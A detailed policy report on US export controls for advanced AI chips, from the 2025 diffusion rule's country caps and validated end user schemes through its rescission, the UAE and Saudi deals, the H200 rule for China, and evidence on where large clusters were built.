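These are totals for everything the company had installed in that country, not new purchases each quarter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set them about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The cap of 120,000 H100s in early 2026 therefore implies that BIS expected frontier clusters of about that size in early 2025. The table also implies that it expected clusters of 320,000 by early 2026.

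The rule would have allowed a single approved operator to have twice as many chips in a country by the end of 2025 as all of that country's ordinary licence holders combined. With the chips allowed under the 2027 cap, the operator could have performed 10^26 operations in about ten and a half days.

In return, the operator's data centres had to meet a version of FedRAMP High, the American standard for cloud systems holding the most sensitive unclassified government data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server halls could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, which would have ruled out Huawei.

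Applicants had to explain how they would prove that the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring ping times, the delay before a machine answers a signal, from secure servers nearby. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, there and back, so a chip that answers within that time cannot be more than about 100 kilometres away. A longer delay is weaker evidence of location, because a slow network can cause it as well as distance.

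The rule left unclear whether the operator's government also had to agree. The guidelines for approved data centres made national status conditional on an arrangement between that government and the United States, but the section on applications provided only that BIS "may" seek such assurances. An operator whose government disliked the terms could not have known from the rule whether it was worth applying.

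Approved operators needed BIS's permission to train a closed model with 10^26 operations or more outside the allied countries. This restriction used the same definition as BIS's new control on model weights, and it exempted models less capable than the best one already published. It also covered the operator's parent and subsidiaries. Operators could still run closed models above the threshold, fine-tune them within limits and rent out chips for running them.

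The rule placed no such restriction on ordinary licence holders, although BIS could have written one into their licences. A company subject to the restriction, with 320,000 H100s, would have needed permission for a training run that another company with 50,000 chips and an ordinary licence might have started without it. BIS seems to have relied on the size of the country allocation to limit ordinary licence holders, which would have worked better in 2027 than in 2025.

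### Universal validated end users

Universal status was for companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies. It suited the large American cloud companies, since a single approval would let them build in any country outside D:5 and Macau, with 180 days' notice to BIS before chips went to a new site. They had no fixed cap. BIS limited them by the share of their computing power that they could install in different places:

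- no more than 25 per cent outside the allied group
- no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group
- for American companies, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States

BIS measured the shares in aggregate TPP, counting every 3A090.a-class chip that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Chips that the company rented from others did not count.

Take an American cloud company with a million H100s, which have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 billion. It could place:

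- 70,000 chips in Malaysia, or in any other single middle-group country
- 250,000 chips in the middle group as a whole, which would mean building in at least four countries
- 500,000 chips outside the United States, including those in the middle group

If the company placed its full 250,000 chips in middle-group countries, it could put another 250,000 in allied countries. The 70,000 chips in Malaysia would be 40 per cent more than the country's whole allocation but would not count against it. They could perform 10^26 operations in about 48 days. But the company would face the same restriction on frontier training as a national validated end user, so it would need permission to train a closed frontier model in Johor, though not in Japan or Norway.

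Universal status limited a company to placing a share of its chips in each country, so larger companies could place more. A smaller American company with 100,000 H100s could place only 7,000 in Malaysia. The rule's wording appears to have let such a company apply for national status there instead and build up to the cap in the table. In 2027 that cap would have exceeded the 7 per cent share of any company with fewer than about 4.6 million H100s. National status would usually have been the better choice for a company that wanted one very large foreign site, while universal status was more useful for building moderate sites in many countries.

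The shares also gave companies a reason to build at home. To put 100,000 H100s in the Emirates, an American company with universal status would have needed 1.43 million in total, at least half of them in the United States.

The location shares applied only to companies with universal status. An American company whose only foreign sites were in allied countries could have used the exception for allied buyers instead, and the rule would then have let it put most of its chips in Norway. Even with universal status it could have put half of them there, because the rule had no separate limit for a single allied country. Companies from the 18 allied countries did not have to keep any share at home.

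### How much one country could have had in total

Because approved operators did not use up the country allocation, the 50,000 chips it allowed were not a ceiling on what a country could host. Suppose that by 2027 two national validated end users had filled their caps in Malaysia, three American cloud companies with a million H100s each had placed 7 per cent of them there, and ordinary licence holders had used the whole allocation:

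- national validated end users: 2 × 320,000 = 640,000
- American cloud companies: 3 × 70,000 = 210,000
- ordinary licence holders: about 50,000
- total: about 900,000 H100s

Malaysia would also have kept any chips it had bought before 2025 and could still have received small orders. BIS would have had to approve all five operators, so this is what the caps permitted, not a prediction. Only the last 50,000 chips would have been exempt from the frontier training restriction.

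In allied countries, the rule would have set no cap on chips for companies from the allied group. It would almost never have allowed data-centre chips of this class into D:5 countries or Macau. In the middle group, the number of chips allowed would have depended less on the country than on how many operators were willing to accept American terms and how many of those BIS approved.

### The same cap in newer chips

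BIS set its limits in TPP, so a buyer that chose more powerful chips would receive fewer of them. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of roughly 54,000, about 3.4 times the H100's score. The fixed limits convert as follows, with rounded numbers of chips:

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 500 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 14,600 |
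| Doubled country allocation | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 29,300 |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 11,700 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 93,800 |

Under the small-order exception, a bank could have bought 62 eight-chip B300 servers a year, compared with 212 H100 servers. Shipments of more than seven B300 servers would have required advance notice to BIS.

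Both columns have the same total TPP, but a cluster of B300s would probably train a model more slowly than a cluster of H100s, because the B300's TPP appears to be based on 4-bit arithmetic. The 67 days in the first example therefore apply to an allocation filled with H100s. A country that bought B300s instead would have had better machines for serving AI products but would have needed longer for a frontier training run.

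The percentage limits on universal validated end users did not have this effect. If a cloud company replaced all its H100s with B300s, its total TPP would rise along with that of its Malaysian site, and it could still place 7 per cent there. An ordinary licence holder in a country that had used its whole allocation could upgrade only by giving up old chips, and giving up 100 H100s would make room for 29 B300s.

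## Why was the diffusion rule dropped, and what governed chip exports afterwards?

The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule after four months of complaints from chip makers, cloud companies and foreign governments, who said its limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to issue one. Until then it enforced the 2023 licence rules, while the White House settled the biggest cases, in the Gulf and China, by negotiation.

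### The case for keeping the largest clusters close

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in January 2025 that the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. He did not want it to follow chip and battery manufacturing, which had moved abroad and which the government was spending hundreds of billions of dollars to bring back. The Gulf states were an obvious concern, because they had cheap energy and governments ready to pay for clusters that American companies might otherwise build at home.

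According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS under Biden wanted to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while still letting companies and countries that accepted its security conditions obtain large clusters.

In a more detailed analysis of the rule that month, Lennart Heim of the policy institute RAND argued that the United States could ask foreign data centres for better security in return for access to advanced AI chips, because nearly all of them depend on American technology. He also thought that Chinese companies could not take over the market soon, because they could not make enough chips. He was less confident about the longer term, because countries with limited access would have time to find other suppliers.

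Some American developers supported the rule. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, backed it in April 2025 but asked BIS to lower the limit on small orders that didn't need a licence, because it thought smugglers could exploit the exemption.

### The objections of companies and governments

Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, complained that officials had drafted the rule, which was more than 200 pages long, in secret. He said it would put bureaucrats in control of how American companies designed and marketed chips, computers and software around the world. Nvidia had the most to lose in sales, but its complaint about procedure had some merit, because BIS had issued a worldwide licensing system in the outgoing administration's last week and invited comments afterwards.

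Oracle went further. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 per cent and hand it to China. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rule, which set no limit on sales to American and allied companies building in allied countries and let approved operators install hundreds of thousands of chips elsewhere. But the rule did pose a particular problem for Oracle, which had announced an investment of more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia. A company with universal status could place only 7 per cent of its computing power in any one middle-group country, such as Malaysia. This limit favoured larger rivals such as Microsoft, whose 7 per cent amounted to far more chips.

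Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that the company could meet the security conditions and wanted the government to keep them, but he objected to the quantity limits. He argued that a bank in Poland or a ministry in India had to decide which technology to build on for the next decade, and might choose a Chinese supplier if it doubted that American companies could deliver. Smith compared this with telecoms, where Huawei had won much of the world's 5G business by offering equipment at prices Western firms could not match.

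Foreign governments disliked the ranking of countries itself. The European Commission said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule treated a German company and a Polish one differently, although both operate in the EU's single market, where goods move freely.

### Could Chinese suppliers have filled the gap?

Both sides wanted the world to use American chips but disagreed about how soon China could export its own in quantity. The best evidence for 2025 came from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, who ordered the bureau not to enforce the rule. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China.

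Huawei's best AI chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, ran at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly four-fifths of an H100's speed. If Huawei had exported all 200,000, they would have matched the computing speed of about 158,000 H100s, slightly more than the diffusion rule's allocation for three middle-group countries. Few buyers could therefore have switched to Huawei that year.

Opponents could reply that the rule's limits ran to the end of 2027 and that guaranteed foreign demand would help Huawei expand. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that four years of American controls had cut his company's share of the Chinese market from 95 per cent to 50 per cent and had pushed Chinese rivals to improve. China's experience is weaker evidence about Poland or India, because the Chinese government was promoting domestic chips anyway. BIS could have raised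 the limits if Huawei had begun to export in volume, but companies planning a data centre could not rely on that.

Smith proposed keeping the diffusion rule's conditions but dropping its limits. Without those limits, operators in Malaysia would have had little reason to accept inspections, which was also a weakness of the approved data centre programme of October 2024.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, thought such elaborate rules were unnecessary. He said AI servers come in racks that weigh about two tons, so an inspector could visit the data centre and count them. Counting racks is a good way to detect large-scale smuggling, but it does not show who is renting them.

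### The announcement of 13 May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rescission two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it explained that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, which he called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS said it would publish a formal rescission and, at some later point, a replacement.

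On the same day, BIS issued guidance that addressed competition from Huawei for foreign customers, which the announcement had not mentioned. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents. One applied General Prohibition 10, the EAR's ban on dealing in goods known to be connected with a violation, to advanced Chinese chips. BIS suspected that Huawei had obtained its Ascend chips in breach of American controls, so a foreign company that bought them might break American law too. BIS first said in a press release that using these chips anywhere in the world was a violation. It then softened this to a warning about risks, and Akin Gump notes that an updated release appeared on 16 May. The other two documents advised companies on how to spot diversion and warned them about letting American chips train Chinese models.

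The administration removed the limit on the supply of American chips and threatened buyers of the main Chinese alternative. This fit its aim of selling more American technology abroad, but it did not settle how BIS would supervise the chips once they arrived.

### The rule stayed on the books

The diffusion rule remained in the EAR until November 2026 because the press release did not repeal it. For the 18 months after the release, the regulations still required a licence for a large order of H100s for India or Brazil unless BIS had approved the buyer in advance, and exporters relied on BIS's promise not to enforce the requirement.

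According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement only for the licence zone of about 40 countries and for companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In practice, this restored the position of late 2024, so a Malaysian company could again buy as many H100s as it could afford.

The headquarters test caused more confusion. BIS created it in 2023 as a separate rule, but the diffusion rule moved the part covering H100-class chips into the new worldwide licence requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, companies could reasonably ask whether the test still applied to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS confirmed that it did in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and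 Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

The diffusion rule's restrictions on frontier training, including training on rented chips, never took effect. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares BIS to someone who throws out a working toaster before buying a new one. The larger gap in the controls was that Chinese companies, which could not lawfully buy the best chips, could apparently rent them in neighbouring countries, where data centres were growing to meet the demand.

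Officials tried to write a replacement. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had drafted licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand, but the draft did not become a rule. Malaysia began requiring its own permits that July, with 30 days' notice, for exports of American AI chips.

In late February 2026, a broader draft went to the White House office that reviews regulations. According to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relies partly on Reuters, it would have required investments from foreign companies. The draft later disappeared from the government's tracking system without explanation, and an official told Reuters that the proposal had never gone beyond an early draft. This evidence is second-hand and the text is unpublished, but it suggests that part of the administration wanted its own worldwide system, with investment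 requirements in place of Biden's country limits.

BIS issued the replacement rule in November 2026. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale sees this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all, which may help to explain the delay.

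### Selling American AI as a package

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would propose packages that combined chips, data centres, models, security and applications for particular countries. The government would help the chosen groups with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

The programme addressed the complaint that the United States offered foreign customers restrictions while China offered them technology. It did not exempt anyone from export controls, so a group selling to Vietnam still needed licences for its chips, although one selling to Malaysia at that time did not. The programme could make an American offer cheaper, but it gave BIS no new information about who would use the computing power.

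### The deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

President Trump arrived in Riyadh on the day BIS announced the rescission. Nvidia said it would supply Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had just launched, with 18,000 GB300 chips and several hundred thousand chips over the following five years. Two days later the American and Emirati governments presented plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. G42 would build it and American companies would run much of the computing. Heim calculated that a site that size could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips.

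The White House said the UAE had agreed to align its security rules with American ones and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported that the two governments had a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

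These were plans, and each shipment still needed a licence. The first licences took months. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the government had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE, but none for G42. In November the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s to G42 and Humain, a limit that press reports took to apply to each company separately.

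The table converts these amounts into H100 equivalents by TPP, counting each GB300 as one chip with the B300's TPP of about 54,000.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Approximate H100s by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | Microsoft in the UAE, licensed | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 6,800 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE, licensed | a further 60,400 A100 equivalents | 19,000 |
| November 2025 | G42, authorised | up to 35,000 GB300s | 119,000 |
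| November 2025 | Humain, authorised | up to 35,000 GB300s | 119,000 |
| May 2025 | UAE, reported preliminary agreement | up to 500,000 advanced chips a year | 1.7 million a year, if all were GB300s |

As before, the conversion overstates how fast the newer chips would train a model, but it allows a comparison with the diffusion rule. G42's authorisation came to about 1.89 billion TPP, more than twice the rule's three-year allocation for the whole UAE. However, the rule would also have let a company with national validated end user status hold 1.9 billion TPP there in early 2026.

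The Trump administration did not treat G42 much more generously than the diffusion rule could have allowed. The bigger difference was in the conditions. The diffusion rule set out the security standards that every approved operator had to meet, down to the windows and guard patrols. The Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain had to satisfy "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them in detail, so outsiders could not judge whether the requirements would stop a Chinese company from using the chips through an intermediary. The government also obtained a promise of investment in American data centres, which the diffusion rule did not require. That investment may help to keep the largest clusters in the United States, but it does not make the ones abroad more secure.

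### The H200 and China

American policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times in the same period. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. That summer the government agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25 per cent. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is nearly seven times the H20's.

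In January 2026 BIS turned this into a rule, moving chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall just inside these limits, while the B300 is far above them. The change applied only to chips already on sale in the United States, and only when they were shipped from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a server sent directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faced a presumption of denial.

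The exporter had to send the chips through the United States, where an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale had to test a sample of each batch before the chips left. This route also let the government collect its share through a 25 per cent tariff, which Trump imposed the same week on certain advanced chips entering the country.

Applicants had to satisfy BIS about American supply as well as Chinese customers:

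- The sale could not delay orders from customers in the United States, or take factory capacity needed for their chips.
- Exports of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50 per cent of the total shipped for use in the United States, measured in TPP.
- The buyer had to check its customers to prevent remote use by military organisations, companies on the Entity List and other prohibited parties.
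- The exporter had to give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The 50 per cent cap was based on a chip's shipments to American customers between the date it first went on sale and the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers by then, it could seek licences for up to 500,000 for China. Those 500,000 chips would have about ten times the TPP that the diffusion rule allotted to India or Iceland for three years. In a single cluster at 35 per cent utilisation, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a week. As American customers moved to newer chips, though, US shipments of the H200 would slow and the cap would almost stop growing.

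BIS's customer checks targeted military users, and an ordinary Chinese AI developer could pass them. BIS could still refuse a licence, but the conditions did not require it to ask how large a model the buyer intended to train. If a Chinese buyer rented out its chips, however, the rule required the exporter to verify that neither the buyer nor its customers would transfer model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. Read literally, this would prevent a cloud customer from publishing its weights. It is unclear whether BIS intended this, and a US exporter would have difficulty checking compliance.

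The rule also treated Chinese companies' data centres abroad more strictly than those at home. A Beijing company's application for 10,000 H200s would get case-by-case review if the chips were for a data centre in Beijing, but would face a presumption of denial if they were for its data centre in Johor, even though American inspectors would probably have had an easier time in Malaysia. One explanation is that BIS wanted to count the chips China received and feared that those in third countries would escape the cap.

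Few chips were sold under the rule at first. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in. The Chinese government had been urging companies to buy domestic chips, and its reluctance to admit American ones limited US sales in a way that neither side of the diffusion debate had stressed.

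### Licence-free chips for chosen companies in the UAE

In July 2026 BIS stopped approving shipments to the UAE one at a time and began approving recipients in advance. It removed the country from D:4, the missile-technology group that had made chip exports there subject to a licence, and added it to A:5, the group of close partners. BIS cited the UAE's military cooperation against Iran, its investments in the United States and its work on export controls.

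Membership of A:5 normally takes a country out of the licence zone for advanced chips. BIS did not allow that to happen. The Federal Register notice kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted transactions only if the final recipient and every end user were on an approved list. The list contained:

- the UAE's government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
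- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrected press reports that advanced computing hardware was licence-free for the whole country. A private Emirati bank or university still needed a licence for an H100 server. It could ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary had to decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

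To stay on the list, G42 and Core42 had to become American companies by April 2027 or apply again. The notice does not specify what becoming American would involve. If a new US parent company were enough, a state-backed Emirati group could be treated as an American one by changing its corporate structure. BIS had worried that Chinese companies might move their headquarters on paper to avoid controls, but here it encouraged a foreign company to do the same to qualify for an exemption.

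The July rule set no limit on the number of chips an approved company could receive. Under the diffusion rule, G42 could have had the equivalent of at most about 320,000 H100s in the UAE in 2027, and Microsoft could have had no more than 7 per cent of its total there. Both could now import as many chips as Nvidia would sell them, although other controls still applied, including those on military uses and on chips for Chinese-owned companies.

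At this point, BIS controlled H100-class chips in the UAE under the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement, which it had otherwise stopped enforcing. When BIS removed that requirement in November 2026, it had to write a separate one for the UAE. This is probably why Holland & Knight list the UAE among the new rule's additions, even though buyers there had needed licences since 2023. The exception for approved companies continued.

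That exception was narrower than the one for American companies in Malaysia or Brazil. It covered only named companies, so a smaller American cloud provider in the UAE had to apply for a licence or ask the Commerce Secretary to add it to the list.

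## Did the controls change where large clusters were built?

US export controls kept the largest clusters of leading chips out of China and led some Chinese companies to rent data centre capacity in Malaysia and Indonesia. Any effect on other companies is much harder to find. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, where a few rich companies can buy chips without a licence, and how quickly they could get electricity probably influenced their choice of sites more than any export rule did. The diffusion rule might have affected construction in the Gulf and South-East Asia, but it never took effect.

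### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) gives the broadest estimate of where chips have gone since 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, used customs records and figures for Chinese production to estimate that 72 per cent of the computing power is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips made there.

Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The diffusion rule would have required American companies with universal status to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. If 72 per cent of the world's total is there, these five companies must have at least 43 per cent of the total in the country, which is about 60 per cent of what they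 own. This is a rough check because the estimates differ in date and method, but as a group the companies would probably have met the requirement without changing their plans.

Epoch AI also estimates the size of individual data centres. In late 2026 it tracked 99 sites, and the five with the most computing power were all American. The table adds two foreign sites for comparison.

| Site | Chip owner | H100 equivalents in operation | Power for computing (megawatts) |
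|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Unknown | 584,000 | 473 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 (likely) | 0 | 0 |

Nusajaya, in Johor, was the fifth-largest site in the world by power in a slightly earlier edition of the list, before Prometheus overtook it. The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* are also in the United States, and each would draw more than 1,500 megawatts.

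Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia region, had about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in early November 2026. That is roughly 80,000 H100 equivalents, about a seventh of Nusajaya's total. Horinger uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. A Chinese developer that wanted a cluster of several hundred thousand leading chips was more likely to find one in Johor than at home, and the chip controls are the obvious reason.

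### How good the data are

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They identify AI data centres by their rows of cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations. They then count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much power the computers can draw, and infer the number of chips from what the owner is thought to have bought. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they misidentified the type of cooling equipment and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. About 80 per cent of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

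Epoch's list covers about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are American, but Epoch includes smaller ones abroad to balance its coverage, so counting sites by country would be misleading. The customs estimate is a better guide to national shares. Epoch often does not know who uses a site. It also treats buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not they are networked, so a site may contain several clusters with different tenants.

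An older Epoch dataset, described in *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues), put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15 per cent in May 2025. It covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's clusters by performance, so the lower Chinese figure in the customs estimate does not show a decline. A 2026 Federal Reserve note treats the older Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public about computing in China.

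Customs records can also be wrong about which country chips are in. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, and some of the hardware that entered Malaysia is probably now in China. The customs series also begins in 2022, the year of the first controls, so it does not show the shares before then.

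### Johor and Batam

Since Malaysia and Indonesia needed no licences for most buyers until November 2026, the amount they built gives some idea of what the diffusion rule would have restricted. The newsletter ChinaTalk used Epoch's data to count sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. Their capacity grew by about 0.7 million H100 equivalents between January and October 2026. The two countries' base allocations under the diffusion rule would have been far smaller:

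- growth at the tracked sites: 700,000 × 15,832 = about 11.1 billion TPP
- combined allocation for 2025 to 2027: 2 × 790 million = 1.58 billion TPP
- ratio: about 7

The first line is probably too low. Epoch measures H100 equivalents by 8-bit speed, but the B300's TPP appears to be based on 4-bit numbers, so a site full of B300s would use up more of an allocation than one would estimate from its H100 equivalents.

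The timing is less certain. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* gives that site 34,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, 282,000 on 22 January 2026 and 584,000 on 2 October 2026. The January figure is based on four buildings that looked complete by then, and some of their chips may have been running in 2025. The October figure is a projection. The last four buildings looked nearly finished in April, and Epoch allowed three months to complete them and three more to fill them with chips. If those buildings are late or half empty, the growth in 2026 would be much smaller than 0.7 million. Even so, Nusajaya's January total was more than five times Malaysia's three-year allocation.

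Nobody outside the companies knows exactly who the tenants of the Johor data centres are. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a technology company with "a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

The larger problem with the comparison is that companies could also have imported chips outside a country's base allocation. Data centre operators could have applied for national validated end user status, which would have allowed each approved company about 270,000 H100s in Malaysia by the end of 2026. The 584,000 H100s in Nusajaya would have needed at least three approved owners. Oracle, which owns the main Batam site, could have used its 7 per cent share under universal status. With enough approvals, the whole build-up would have been legal.

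But BIS would have had to grant those approvals, and applicants would have had to name their customers. An operator whose main customer was ByteDance would have had a hard time getting approved. The diffusion rule would therefore have given BIS a say over almost all of the growth in Johor.

### The Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, and by November 2026 they had far less computing power in operation than they had announced. The first part of Abu Dhabi's five-gigawatt campus, which OpenAI will use, had no chips running, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November. This finding relies partly on old evidence, since the latest detailed satellite image is from November 2025 and shows two unfinished buildings. Epoch expected the buildings to open in December 2026 with 253,000 H100 equivalents, and the site to reach about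 two million by early 2028.

Microsoft has the best-documented AI computing capacity in the UAE. Under the licences granted up to 2024, it came to the equivalent of about 6,800 H100s, measured by total processing performance (TPP). If all the chips licensed in September 2025 have arrived, the total is about 26,000, roughly half the UAE's base allocation under the diffusion rule. The UAE has probably not yet exceeded the rule's strictest limit.

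The two Stargate buildings would exceed it five times over if they opened as expected. They would contain at least 4 billion TPP (253,000 × 15,832), just under the 4.27 billion allowed for a single approved operator at that date. With B300-class chips, they would probably exceed that limit too.

Saudi Arabia is a worse test because, without a count of the chips running there in 2026, there is nothing to compare with its allocation. Epoch AI's older cluster list includes a first phase for the developer DataVolt at Neom, planned for 2028, and a 500-megawatt second phase for Humain, the state-backed AI company, planned for 2030.

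Licensing seems to have delayed the start of construction in the Gulf without slowing the work itself. The Stargate buildings in Abu Dhabi should take about 18 months from land clearing to operation, while Nusajaya's first two buildings took at most 19. But work in Abu Dhabi started two years later than at Nusajaya. Land clearing began on 9 June 2025, less than four weeks after the American and Emirati governments presented the campus, which suggests that the developers were waiting for the US government.

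After that, construction seems to have been a bigger constraint than licences. When the Commerce Department authorised chips for G42 in November 2025, the buildings for them were still unfinished. A similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, fell more than a year behind schedule. War added another obstacle in 2026, and Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

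### The applications BIS sent back

The most direct evidence that licensing decided whether a cluster went ahead concerns Chinese companies. According to ChinaTalk, a House disclosure on 19 November 2026 showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without action, neither approving nor denying them, so the companies still lacked the licences they needed.

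The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so the order came to about 17.7 billion TPP, more than seven times the three countries' combined allocation under the diffusion rule. ChinaTalk compares the order to all the computing power that Chinese companies were renting abroad.

Even without BIS's restrictions, ByteDance and Alibaba might not have installed all 1.12 million chips. Nusajaya's first buildings needed about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, and an H200 draws about the same power. At that rate the order would have required about 1.6 gigawatts, three and a half times Nusajaya's current capacity. They might have struggled to find that much electricity, or asked for more chips than they expected to get.

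The headquarters test did not keep ByteDance out of Malaysia, because it could rent chips there. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in 500 server racks, worth about $2.5 billion, that ByteDance would use for research and development. Aolani, a cloud company with a Cayman Islands holding structure, would legally own the cluster, and Nvidia had no objection. Export controls prevented ByteDance from owning the chips but had little effect on where it used them. They may also have limited the cluster's size, since the companies wanted to buy far more chips.

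The Chinese government also influenced where clusters were built. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* cited a Reuters report that the United States had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. None had shipped, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), China required each company to keep most of its allowance, by then reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

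US licensing policy was stricter on H200s for Chinese companies' data centres abroad than on H200s for China, but Beijing wanted the chips to go abroad. Neither government's policy alone explains where the chips ended up.

The Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai data centre operator, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia one day after the November 2026 rule took effect and four days after announcing the deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Damac reportedly provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing. The company did not comment, but the timing suggests that the rule probably caused the reversal.

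### Electricity, land and neighbours

Most of the American lead can be explained without export controls. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) modelled the returns on data centre projects and found that they depended most on how long it takes to get a site connected and running. Energy prices and tax breaks mattered less, though politicians tend to discuss them more. Projects move faster in the United States than in most countries, and the largest American technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Carnegie Endowment warns that grid limits and slow permitting make the American lead fragile.

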